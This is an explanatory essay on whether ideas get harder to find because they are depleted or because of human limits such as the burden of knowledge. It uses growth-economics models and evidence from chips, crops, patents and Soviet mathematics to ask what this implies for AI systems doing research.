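# Do Ideas Get Harder to Find for AI Researchers, or Only for Human Ones?

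## What falling research productivity means

Research productivity is a field's rate of progress divided by its research effort. In most of the fields where economists have measured it, it has been falling for decades, and progress has kept its pace only because the number of researchers has kept growing. Computer chips are the standard example. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, held from the early 1970s well into the 2010s. But Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that a doubling eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start.

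That number could have two explanations. The remaining ideas about chips may be harder for anyone to find. Or the people looking may have changed, because an engineer today has more to learn before contributing anything and works in a bigger team inside a bigger company. The distinction hardly matters to a government setting a research budget, since the cost is the same either way, but it matters a good deal once AI systems do the research. They would face the same stock of undiscovered ideas but need not share an engineer's constraints.

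### How economists measured the fall

Research productivity is calculated by dividing one quantity by another, and most of the work is in choosing the two quantities. To measure effort, Bloom and colleagues divide spending on research and development (R&D) by what a college graduate earns, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. This measure includes laboratories' spending on equipment as well as labour. It also adjusts for differences in researchers' ability, since a field that expands quickly may have to hire weaker people, who earn less and therefore count for less.

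*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* measures research output as a growth rate rather than a count of inventions, so an "idea" is whatever improves a technology by a fixed percentage. This convention matters more than it seems to. The working-paper version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) concedes that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

For the whole US economy, the output measure is growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not account for. This growth has been roughly stable since the 1930s, with some decline, while research effort rose 23-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year, halving about every 13 years. Nearly all of the fall comes from the rise in effort, and the slowdown in growth contributes a factor of less than two.

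An economy-wide figure like this can mislead, though. If the economy keeps adding products and spreads its researchers across them, total research effort can rise while the effort behind each product stays the same, and research on any one product could be as productive as ever. To rule this out, Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation within narrow fields.

| Field and period | Research effort | Research productivity |
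|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930s to 2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Corn yields, breeding and genetics only, 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold |
| Corn yields, with crop protection, 1969–2009 | up 5-fold | down 12-fold |
| Cotton yields, with crop protection, 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold |
| New drugs approved in the US, 1970–2014 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold |
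| Heart disease deaths, effort in clinical trials, 1968–2011 | up 24-fold | down 25-fold |

Research productivity falls in nearly every case, but the size of the fall depends heavily on which research counts as relevant, as the two rows for corn show. The fall isn't always steady, either. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s, then less. In 1985 each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, and by 2006 with just over one. Bloom and colleagues also looked at publicly traded US companies, using growth in sales, staff or market value as a rough stand-in for ideas, and found research productivity falling in more than 85% of them. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a newsletter survey of this literature, adds that the economists Boeing and Hünermund found a similar decline among German firms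 and a steeper one among Chinese firms, so the cause is probably not peculiar to the United States.

One objection to these case studies is that they count research aimed at outputs they don't measure. Plant breeders, for example, also work on drought resistance, which doesn't raise yields in a wet year. The objection is fair and could make the estimated fall in productivity smaller, but it can't plausibly overturn the finding that productivity fell. By the survey's calculation, for corn research to be as productive as it ever was, the share aimed at yields would have to have shrunk by 83 to 95%. For chip research, the share aimed at fitting in more transistors would have to have fallen from all of the research to about a twentieth.

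*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. It links US Census records on private firms to patents, and examines separately how research spending leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth. Across all firms, patents per dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017. A firm that raised its R&D spending by 1% got about 0.26% more patents at the start of the period and 0.48% more by the end. Firms whose patents grew faster also saw faster growth in sales per worker, and that relationship did not weaken. But the growth left over after accounting for patents fell, which could reflect regulation, market structure or weaker spillovers between firms.

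Patents are only some of the ideas that matter, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and an idea worth patenting in 1977 may have differed in size from one worth patenting in 2017. Still, their result is a good reason not to rely on the 41-fold figure, which also reflects everything else that affects an economy. It is a much weaker objection to the chip figure, because a transistor count is a physical quantity, and changes in market structure can't reduce the number of transistors on a chip that engineers know how to make.

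### The idea production function

Economists summarise all this in one equation, the idea production function, which goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995:

g = a × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and g is its growth rate, about 35% a year under Moore's law. S is research effort. The constant a represents the other factors that affect how much a unit of effort achieves.

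The crowding exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress increases when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress. If it is 0.75, twice the effort gives only about 1.7 times the progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work or can't usefully divide it up.

The difficulty exponent β (beta) describes how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress. If β is 0, past progress has no effect. If β is 1, each doubling of the technology halves the growth that a given effort produces, and if β is 3, each doubling cuts that growth to an eighth.

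Many economists write the same equation for the absolute amount added each year instead of the percentage. The technology then appears with an exponent φ (phi) equal to 1 − β. The translation is worth doing, because it shows how much "harder" depends on units. For chips, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 0.2, so φ is 0.8. Since φ is above zero, a chip researcher today adds far more transistors per year than a predecessor did in 1971. It's only as a percentage of what already exists that the contribution has shrunk. For the US economy they put β at 3.4, which makes φ about −2.4, and there even the absolute gain per researcher gets smaller. (The figure is sensitive to how one adjusts for wages: Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, get 2.5 and 2.6 with two other wage series. The chip estimate stays at 0.2.)

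What's New Under the Sun gives two reasons to measure research output in percentages, despite the objection that the percentage can fall even when researchers are no worse at their work. In its example, a cook who invents one recipe a year expands a book of ten recipes by 10% and a book of a hundred by 1%, without having become any worse at inventing recipes. The first reason is that researchers also get better tools as the economy advances, so standard growth models predicted that constant effort would sustain a constant percentage. The second is that people have come to rely on percentage growth, so it is useful to know how much research effort it takes.

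The returns to research, r, equal the ratio of the two exponents, λ / β. If the technology grows at a steady rate, growth in effort must offset growth in difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of the technology. This makes r the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of effort. Roughly, r is the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With λ set to 1, r is 5 using the chip estimate and about 0.3 using the economy-wide estimate.

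Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, at nearly 7% a year against about 5%, yet chips have by far the smaller β because chip technology improved much faster. Dividing a 7% annual fall by 35% annual growth gives 0.2, while dividing 5% by 1.5% gives more than 3. So a steep fall in research productivity may only show that people put a lot of effort into a field and made a lot of progress, and doesn't by itself show that the field is running out of ideas.

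These estimates are all uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that λ is hard to separate from β because effort and technology have both been rising all along, so either crowding (λ) or growing difficulty (β) could explain why output per researcher fell. If λ is 0.75 instead of 1, the decline in US research productivity shrinks from 5.3% a year to 4.1% in the working paper's calculation, and β shrinks too. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) finds that in many datasets, no measure of research effort explains the path of progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. That assumption is implausible, which suggests that data in which effort and technology both rise smoothly can reveal little about how one affects the other.

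### Two readings of the same curve

The depletion reading holds that people find the easier ideas first, so the remaining ones take more effort for any searcher to find. Karnofsky, in *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, compares innovation to mining. The ore is there no matter who digs, and early miners take what lies near the surface. He denies that modern culture has become worse at finding ideas, and says they get harder to find "because that's just how it is".

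The human-limits reading attributes falling research productivity to people and their institutions. The best-known version is the burden of knowledge, the growing amount a person must learn before they can add anything new. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may have shifted their R&D towards defending their market position, and that a decline in basic research may have hurt everything that depends on it. The blog Nintil, discussing the chip data with Intel in mind, asks whether some companies have just become worse at finding ideas. Research productivity measured on Intel alone fell 347-fold, but much of that is an artefact, because Intel accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971 and then grew enormously. The question is still reasonable, and the industry-wide figure doesn't answer it.

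A fall in research productivity can't show whether ideas are getting scarcer or researchers are getting less effective, because the idea production function captures both effects in a single parameter, β. Suppose that, as a field advances, the growing scarcity of ideas alone would make research productivity fall in proportion to A^(−d), and that researchers' declining effectiveness, as they have more to learn, would alone make it fall in proportion to A^(−h). Together they make it fall in proportion to A^(−(d+h)). Fitting the function to data on progress and effort, however many years the data cover, recovers only β, the sum of d and h, and not their separate values. A β of 3 could mean that ideas are running out while researchers are as good as ever, or that plenty of ideas remain but researchers are becoming less effective because they have more to learn.

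The human cause may be unrelated to how far the field has advanced. If laboratories became more bureaucratic every year, *a* would drift down while *A* drifted up, and a calculation that treats *a* as constant would attribute the resulting slowdown to ideas getting harder to find. Fort and colleagues similarly argue that one can always match the data by picking a suitable β for each field and period, so the match is no evidence that accumulated knowledge is what slows research.

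Citations in science present the same problem. New Things Under the Sun's *Science is getting harder* reports that the share of citations going to papers from the previous ten years has fallen in almost every field. The older papers may contain bigger discoveries, or, as Cui, Wu and Evans suggest, scientists may be older on average than they used to be and cite the papers they grew up with. The citation counts are compatible with either explanation. Choosing between them requires studying the scientists separately from the science, or having a different kind of researcher, such as AI, work on the same problems.

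### When AI does the research

For AI, the technology is largely software, and its improvement is usually measured by algorithmic progress, the fall in computing power needed to reach the same performance. For example, Erdil and colleagues tracked the chess program Stockfish from 2013 to 2024 and found that successive versions needed less computation to play equally well, with a sudden drop in 2020 when its developers added neural networks. If a new version needs half the computation to play equally well, A has doubled.

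AI research is unusual because its output can become its input. If an AI researcher needs half the computation, twice as many copies can run on the same chips, so S rises with A. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), once AI does all of the research, progress slows if r is below 1, because rising difficulty outweighs the gain in researchers. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same pace. It accelerates for as long as r stays above 1, unless something else, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, prevents it.

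That r should use the β that AI researchers will face, but every historical estimate of β comes from human research. If part of the measured β reflects human limits that AI systems don't share, their r is higher than the historical record implies, possibly by enough to move it from below 1 to above it.

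## The view that ideas run out for any searcher

If depletion is the whole explanation, an AI system that takes over a field would start where the humans stopped and face the same hard ideas and the same difficulty exponent.

Growth theorists call depletion "fishing out", because the first people to fish a pond catch the easiest fish. Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, contrasts it with "standing on shoulders", the help that earlier discoveries give later researchers. If β comes entirely from the ideas themselves, fishing out outweighs that help in the US economy as a whole, where φ is below zero, but not in chips.

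Karnofsky also argues that if ideas are like ore waiting to be mined, an innovator mainly makes a discovery sooner than someone else would have. He doubts that a clone of Shakespeare born today would reach Shakespeare's stature, and guesses that the clone would at best have a career like the screenwriter Aaron Sorkin's. On this view, the number of searchers matters most, and population growth or AI could raise it. He expects less from reforming culture and institutions.

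His fuller statement of the view, *Where's Today's Beethoven?*, compares the mining explanation with two others: that people in the past were better at innovation, and that critics overrate old work. In *Reader reactions and update on "Where's Today's Beethoven"*, he says he had understated the case for the second. That weakens the evidence from the arts, where critics' opinions are the measure of output, but hardly affects the evidence from chips or crops.

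The mining comparison doesn't show how quickly ideas get harder to find. That requires a model, and the earliest good one came from sugarcane breeding. *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) describes a station in Barbados that grew seedlings from random crosses and kept the best. The station released ten important commercial varieties between 1902 and 1912, but only one between 1914 and 1928. In the 1930s, the random-cross programme was testing about 13,000 seedlings for each successful variety. By then the station had also started a second programme, in which breeders chose the parent plants for particular traits. Its first five successes took about 1,800 seedlings each, and the next nine took about 2,700 each.

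These figures separate depletion from human limits better than most. The two programmes ran at the same station in the same decade, so a general decline in breeders or their institutions can't explain why one needed several times as many seedlings as the other. The breeders had largely used up what random crossing could offer, then found a better population to search, and that one started to run down too.

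Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) applied the same reasoning to a whole economy. In his model, researchers' ideas arrive at random, each with a quality drawn from a probability distribution, and an idea is worth patenting only if it beats the best one so far. As the best idea improves, researchers need to try more ideas to beat it. Kortum used this to explain why the number of US patents had stayed roughly flat for decades while the number of researchers rose sharply.

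### The best of n draws

Suppose that the quality of ideas follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1. Each extra unit of quality then makes an idea about 2.7 times rarer. If a searcher draws *n* ideas, how good is the best one likely to be?

The tenth draw has a 1 in 10 chance of being the best so far, because each of the ten is equally likely to be the best. When a draw does set a record, it beats the old one by 1 on average, a special property of the exponential distribution. So the tenth draw adds 1/10 to the expected best, the hundredth adds 1/100, and the total after *n* draws is

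1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

where ln is the natural logarithm. Each tenfold increase in draws therefore adds about 2.3, however many draws came before.

The best of *n* draws grows faster than in the exponential case if the distribution has a fat tail, meaning that extremely good ideas are less rare. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, where the chance that a draw exceeds x is x^(−θ), and a smaller θ (theta) means a fatter tail. The best draw then grows in proportion to n^(1/θ). The table compares the exponential case with a Pareto distribution whose θ is 2.

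| Draws so far | Chance that the next draw is a new best | Expected best, exponential | Expected best, Pareto (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 10 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 100 | about 1 in 100 | 5.2 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | 7.5 | 56 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | 9.8 | 177 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 100,000 | 12.1 | 560 |

The second column is the same for both distributions. Jones proves that this holds for essentially any continuous distribution, so new records always become rarer at the same rate in this kind of model. Fields differ in how much each record improves on the last. With exponential draws, the improvement stays the same in absolute terms, so it shrinks as a percentage. With Pareto draws, it stays the same as a percentage on average, which is why Kortum needed the Pareto distribution to get steady growth from a steadily growing number of researchers.

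Kortum's model with Pareto draws is a special case of the idea production function. If each researcher makes one draw a year, λ is 1 and β equals θ, so the returns to research, r, are 1/θ. The difficulty exponent, β, then measures how thin the tail of the distribution is. But to match the chip estimate, θ would have to be 0.2, a tail so fat that the average draw would be infinitely good. It's more plausible that chip engineers drew from a distribution that kept improving as they learned, rather than from a fixed one.

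### What a better searcher gains

An AI researcher might choose its experiments much better than a human does. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, model this choice as a ranking, in which a predictive model orders the candidate designs and researchers test the most promising first. With exponential draws, a human who runs 1,000 experiments can expect a best result of 7.5. If the ranking made each of the AI's experiments worth a hundred of the human's, the same number of experiments would be equivalent to 100,000 draws, and the AI could expect a best result of 12.1.

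The difference is the logarithm of 100, about 4.6, and it is still 4.6 after each has run a million experiments. From then on, both must double their total number of experiments to gain another 0.7. Economists would call this a level effect, a one-time gain that doesn't change how fast research gets harder. The advantage is also constant in the fat-tailed case, where with θ at 2 the AI's best stays ten times as good as the human's.

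In a field that humans have already worked on, the gain would take time to arrive. If humans have run the same number of experiments every year for a century, and the AI then takes over without increasing that number, its first year is worth a hundred human years. That doubles the field's total and adds about 0.7 to the best found so far, which would have taken humans another century. But adding another 0.7 requires doubling the total again, and the total is now growing quickly. After ten years the AI has added 2.4, and after 99 years it is progressing no faster than the humans were when they stopped.

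Whether 4.6 is a lot depends on the units. If quality is the logarithm of something, such as the efficiency of a program, then adding 4.6 makes the program a hundred times as efficient. As Jones points out, drawing the logarithm of quality from an exponential distribution is the same as drawing quality from a Pareto distribution. So a field can look thin-tailed on one scale and fat-tailed on another, and the first column of results alone isn't enough to conclude that a better searcher gains little.

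The hundredfold figure is also easier to imagine in some fields than in others, because a searcher still has to test the ideas it picks. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, divides research into choosing questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing them. In drug discovery, AI can screen billions of candidate molecules, but clinical trials still take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug. In software, nearly all the stages are digital, so an AI can repeat the whole cycle thousands of times.

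All these calculations hold the number of experiments per year constant. If that number can rise, depletion alone doesn't imply that progress slows. Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* gives an example in which each step forward takes twice as many inventors as the last but makes ten times as many available, so progress accelerates even though ideas keep getting harder to find.

### Hard ceilings

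Ideas can also run out in a stricter sense. A given computer can run only a finite number of programs, so any precisely defined task has a best one that no researcher can improve on. Mathematicians can sometimes prove what the limit is. Any method that sorts a million items by comparing them two at a time needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which dates from the 1940s, never needs more than 19 million, so even a perfect searcher couldn't reduce the worst case by more than about 3%.

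Such limits apply only to the task as stated. A program that sorts numbers by their digits doesn't compare them in pairs, so the limit doesn't constrain it. Nobody has proved such a limit for an ability as broad as writing software or doing research.

Estimates for AI as a whole are therefore rough. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* measures the distance to those limits in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency. It estimates that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude (a trillionfold, or about 40 doublings), and possibly more. Better chips could add about two orders of magnitude within the current paradigm, and about six in total if they approached Landauer's limit, a physical bound on the energy efficiency of computing.

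According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, though the estimates are very uncertain. At threefold a year, software would reach a ceiling 12 orders of magnitude away in about 25 years, and at tenfold in 12. If AI researchers made progress ten times faster, reaching it would take between one and three years. So a ceiling could be too far away to matter to human researchers and still stop an AI-driven acceleration fairly early.

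The estimate of 12 is too rough to rely on heavily, however, because little work seems to have gone into it. In a discussion of the forecast *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, its author says that a week of reading and interviewing experts might substantially improve the estimate of where the limits lie.

Progress would also slow before reaching a ceiling. If an idea's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected best is about 0.91 after 10 draws, 0.99 after 100 and 0.999 after 1,000. A searcher that makes a hundred times as many draws gains a lot at the start but almost nothing near the ceiling.

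### New ideas make new combinations

The main objection to depletion is that finding one idea creates others, unlike mining ore. For example, nobody could have invented the electric headlight before the light bulb. In *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*, Jason Crawford argues from history that people will keep discovering new areas of innovation even as old ones slow down.

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) turned this into a model in which researchers produce new ideas by combining old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. Matt Clancy works through an example in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*. A hundred ideas can form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs are useful, testing them all yields 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untested pairs, which yield about 61 more. Growth looks roughly exponential for a few rounds, but the sixth round has about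 1.6 million untested pairs and the seventh has 153 million.

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) explain the Industrial Revolution with a model of this kind. In their account, people combined and modified earlier goods in much the same way for at least 200,000 years, which made a very long period of slow change followed by an explosion inevitable. If this process alone determined how hard ideas are to find, they would get easier to find for everyone, and the evidence of falling research productivity would be hard to explain.

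Weitzman himself answers that someone has to turn the possible combinations into something usable. If each pair cost $1 million to test, the entire US economy of 2020 could have paid for 21 million tests a year, enough for the sixth round of Clancy's example but not for the seventh. From then on, growth is limited by the resources that go into research rather than by the supply of combinations. AI could then speed up growth, since AI researchers are such a resource and their number can grow quickly. But this requires the share of useful combinations to stay constant, which is not guaranteed.

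Jones drops that requirement. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* he treats each idea as a recipe that either includes or leaves out each of *N* ingredients, so there are 2^N possible recipes. Their quality varies, and most are bad. Researchers add ingredients over time and use the best recipe they have.

Ten ingredients can make 1,024 recipes, and if recipe quality is exponentially distributed, the best one has an expected quality of 7.5. With 20 ingredients there are about a million recipes and the expected best is 14.4. With 40 there are about a trillion and it is 28.3. The number of recipes grows exponentially, but the best one improves only in proportion to the number of ingredients, because the logarithm in the best-of-n formula cancels the exponent in 2^N. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, so does the technology. In Jones's model, the number of ingredients can keep growing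 at a steady rate only if the number of researchers grows too.

In this setting, an AI researcher that evaluated a hundred times as many recipes would raise the value of the best one it found by only 4.6, less than seven extra ingredients would add. In a field with a thousand ingredients, that is an improvement of less than 1%. The AI would gain much more by bringing in new ingredients faster.

Jones himself shows that steady growth isn't guaranteed either. The same growth in ingredients makes technology accelerate if quality follows a lognormal distribution, whose tail is somewhat fatter. If quality follows a Gompertz distribution, whose tail is thinner, technology improves by a constant amount each year, so its percentage growth falls toward zero. Whether combinations can offset depletion therefore depends on how rare the best ideas are, which nobody has measured directly.

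Patents offer some indirect evidence. Kortum's model implies a constant flow of new patents, while Jones's implies a growing one, since each new idea is a smaller improvement. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, as Kortum's model implies, but in 2019 they received 186,000, and the US patent office granted 390,000 in total. In Kortum's model, that rise would mean an eightfold increase in economic growth, which didn't happen. Legal changes may have made patents easier to get, but a count of "breakthrough" patents, which other economists identified from the patents' text, also rose more than 20-fold over the 20th century. Fort and colleagues also found an increase in patents per dollar of R&D, which fits Jones's model better than Kortum's.

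The weak point of Jones's model is the effort needed to sort through all those recipes. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates this with recipes whose quality is normally distributed around zero. Finding one better than 0 takes two tries on average, finding one better than 1 takes about six, and finding one better than 5 takes more than three million. If every try used up resources, progress would slow, because the number of tries needed grows faster than exponentially, while resources grow exponentially at best. Jones replies that experts discard bad combinations with almost no effort, as chess grandmasters do with bad moves, so only the promising ones take time.

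AI might be able to do that sorting when humans no longer can. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, model AI as a way to predict which combinations have the most potential, and expect it to speed up discovery. They also argue that for any AI, some number of ideas will be too large to search efficiently. Even 266 ideas have about 10^80 possible combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. No AI could check them all, but a good searcher wouldn't need to. The argument shows that a limit exists, but gives little evidence about whether AI research is near it.

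### Where depletion depends on the searcher

Depletion affects every searcher equally only if they all draw from the same distribution and that distribution stays fixed. Jones defends the second condition by arguing that every possible technology, past or future, has some productivity, and that the distribution of those productivities is just a fact. Smartphones had to come after semiconductors because semiconductors are an ingredient, but that order doesn't require the distribution to shift.

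But *Innovation as a search process*, a teaching note on Kortum's model, points out that researchers learn as the state of the art improves. Instead of drawing at random from all possible technologies, they direct their search towards ones more advanced than anything they would have thought of before. If their worst new idea is always half as good as the current best, then with Pareto draws and θ at 2, each idea has a 1 in 4 chance of beating it, however advanced the field is. A constant number of researchers then produces constant growth, without depletion. Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, left out such learning from other people's discoveries to keep the model simple, and said that he had no prior belief that it was unimportant.

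This learning is central to Evenson and Kislev's account. In their model, applied research searches a distribution and basic research improves it. Without basic research, one more trial eventually costs more than it is likely to gain, and the technology stagnates for good. If basic research advances at a steady rate, the technology eventually advances at the same rate. The question then becomes whether better places to search are themselves getting harder to find. The sugarcane breeders found only a few in the history of their crop, too few to show a trend.

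The one-time gain of 4.6 also depended on the AI's advantage being fixed. If its judgement kept improving, so that each experiment was worth ten times as many draws as the year before, the expected best would rise by about 2.3 a year, even with exponential draws and a constant number of experiments. AI research is unusual because better judgement is one of the things it produces. But improvements in judgement may also get harder to find, so it is unclear whether they could continue at this rate.

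The mining picture also assumes that the same ideas are easy to find for everyone. If AI finds some ideas easy that humans find hard, it would have new ground to work even after humans had used up the ideas that were easy for them, much as the Barbados breeders did when they began choosing the parents. But AI could equally end up searching the same ground as humans. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) discuss evidence for both possibilities in *Bridging Distant Ideas*. One study found that natural scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. Another found that after AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins, basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased relative to research on other proteins. Both studies concern human scientists using AI as a tool,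 so they are weak evidence about where an AI would look if it chose the problems itself.

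## The view that the growing burden of knowledge slows humans

The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones behind the idea production function) argues that the burden of knowledge slows human research, and would slow it even if good ideas were as plentiful as ever. Nobody is born knowing any science, and each generation's discoveries add to what the next one has to study. Because learning a new field takes years, people mostly look for ideas close to what they already know.

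*The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2008) starts from the premise that knowledge is hard to pass on. A company can sell a machine or a patent in a day, but an engineer's successor has to spend years learning what the engineer knew. Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones adds that researchers must first climb onto those shoulders, which takes longer as knowledge accumulates.

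### From more knowledge to less output

In the model, each young person chooses between an ordinary job and research. Those who choose research also pick a field and decide how much of its underlying knowledge to master. An aircraft designer, for example, could learn fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and materials science, or only one of them. Learning more gives a researcher more knowledge to combine into new ideas, but it takes more education.

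As technology advances, there is more to know about every part of the field. Newcomers respond by getting more education and specialising more narrowly. The extra education leaves less of their careers for research, an effect that Jones's 2005 working paper of the same title includes but the later version omits for simplicity. Specialising leaves researchers with less knowledge to combine, so they have fewer ideas, and they need colleagues to develop the ideas they do have. Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor joined him in developing it, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin, who did.

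Suppose that each time technology doubles, the knowledge in a field also doubles, but newcomers learn only 41% more than their predecessors. The share of the field each newcomer covers then falls to about 71% of what it was. If a researcher's output is proportional to that share, output per person falls by 29%. After three doublings, each researcher covers about 35% of the share that the first generation covered, and a field that one person could once master needs a team of three.

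More generally, let the knowledge in a field grow in proportion to A^k, where A is the level of technology as before, and let the amount a newcomer learns grow in proportion to A^m. The share of the field that one person covers then changes in proportion to A^(m−k), which shrinks if k is larger than m. If w measures how strongly output depends on that share, Jones's model gives a difficulty exponent of

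β = d + w(k − m)

where d is the part of β that comes from the ideas themselves, after allowing for any help from earlier discoveries. In the example, k is 1, m is 0.5 and w is 1, so the burden of knowledge adds 0.5 to β.

Since data on growth can't separate the two terms, evidence for the burden has to come from the researchers themselves.

### What inventors' careers show

Jones designed the model to explain several facts about inventors, which he found in a database of 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. Patents don't give ages, so he looked up inventors on a public-records website and found birth dates for about 56,000 of them. He also drew on his earlier work on Nobel Prize winners.

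| Measure | Trend | How general it is |
|---|---|---|
| Age at first patent, 1985–1999 | up 0.66 years per decade | up in 29 of 36 technology categories |
| Chance that a solo inventor's next patent is in a different field, 1975–1993 | down about 6% per decade | down in 34 of 36 categories |
| Inventors per patent, 1975–1999 | up from 1.73 to 2.33 | up in all 36 categories |
| Age of Nobel winners at their prize-winning work, 1873–1998 | up 5.8 years per century | 544 observations in the sciences and economics |
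| Age of Nobel winners at their highest degree, 1858–1990 | up 4.1 years per century | 505 observations |

The ages at first patent are the weakest of these figures. Birth dates were available for only 7.5% of US inventors, nearly all of whom had not yet signed their rights over to an employer. Jones also counted only inventors who first appeared between the ages of 25 and 35, because older ones might have had patents from before the database begins. This ten-year window limits how much the average age can change, so the true rise may be larger. The Nobel figures cover a much longer period and also show ages rising, although the year of the work explains less than 3% of the variation in winners' ages.

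Jones also compared fields. To measure how much knowledge lies behind a patent, he counted the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Inventors with more knowledge behind their patents worked in larger teams and switched fields less often. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. But inventors in fields with more knowledge behind their patents were hardly any older at their first patent. The average age was about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories, including furniture and nuclear equipment.

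That is surprising if deeper fields take longer to learn. Jones's explanation is that people choose their field as well as their training. If a career in drug research required more education for the same income, fewer people would enter it, and those who did would face less competition and earn more. Incomes would keep adjusting in this way until careers in all fields were equally attractive. In the model, researchers spend a fixed fraction of their lifetime income on education, so they get the same amount of education in every field, and those in deeper fields specialise more. Jones already knew that education was similar across fields when he built the model, so explaining this is weaker evidence for the model than a successful prediction would be.

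Jones's argument from the trends over time is more convincing. He finds that inventors are starting later and also specialising more, which is hard to explain unless there is more to learn. If people were studying longer for some unrelated reason, such as employers demanding more degrees, they should know more of their field than their predecessors did, rather than specialise more.

### Soviet mathematics as a test

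Teams may also have grown for other reasons. Travel and communication became cheaper, equipment became more expensive, and people who would once have been thanked in the acknowledgements are now listed as co-authors. In *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013) used the collapse of the Soviet Union as a case in which the amount of knowledge jumped but these other things didn't.

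Soviet mathematicians led the world in some subfields, but their government restricted foreign travel and publication, and few Western researchers read Russian. When the restrictions ended around 1990, many unfamiliar results reached the West. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* that he had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might help. A Soviet colleague then told him that mathematicians in the Soviet Union had worked extensively on such problems.

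Agrawal and his co-authors ranked 33 subfields of theoretical mathematics by the ratio of Soviet to American papers in the late 1980s. They compared the three most Soviet-dominated subfields (integral equations, Fourier analysis and partial differential equations) with the three least (geometry, manifolds and commutative rings). Their sample was about 133,000 papers from 1970 to 2010, and they left out every paper with a Soviet author, so that new collaborations with Soviet mathematicians couldn't affect the result.

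Teams grew from an average of 1.34 authors before 1990 to 1.78 after in the Soviet-rich subfields, and from 1.26 to 1.55 in the Soviet-poor ones. After adjusting for differences between subfields and years, Agrawal and colleagues estimate that team size grew about 8% more in the Soviet-rich subfields. The gap between the two groups had been stable for two decades and began to widen only after 1990. In a smaller sample of papers, Western authors in the Soviet-rich subfields also cited more Soviet work, which would be expected if they were absorbing it.

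Mathematicians in those subfields also became more specialised. The number of topics an author published on over five years fell by about 7% relative to the Soviet-poor subfields. Among authors five years into their careers the fall was 6%, but when the study followed the same individuals over time, it was only about 1%. This fits Jones's model quite well, because in the model people decide how broad to be when they train and change little afterwards.

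The result is less robust when the comparison includes all 33 subfields. Teams still grew more in the ten most Soviet-dominated subfields than in the rest, but the relationship between a subfield's exact rank and its team growth isn't statistically significant.

Mathematicians, as well as mathematical knowledge, came out of the Soviet Union, which suggests a different explanation for the collaboration. With more people competing for jobs and space in journals, mathematicians might have started collaborating just to spread their risks. Borjas and Doran examine the émigrés' effect on the American profession in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), the study that introduced the ranking of subfields. American mathematicians whose work overlapped with that of the Soviets became less productive. They were more likely to move to weaker institutions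 or stop publishing, and less likely to write outstanding papers. The émigrés made up for the lost output, but Borjas and Doran find no evidence that they greatly increased the total.

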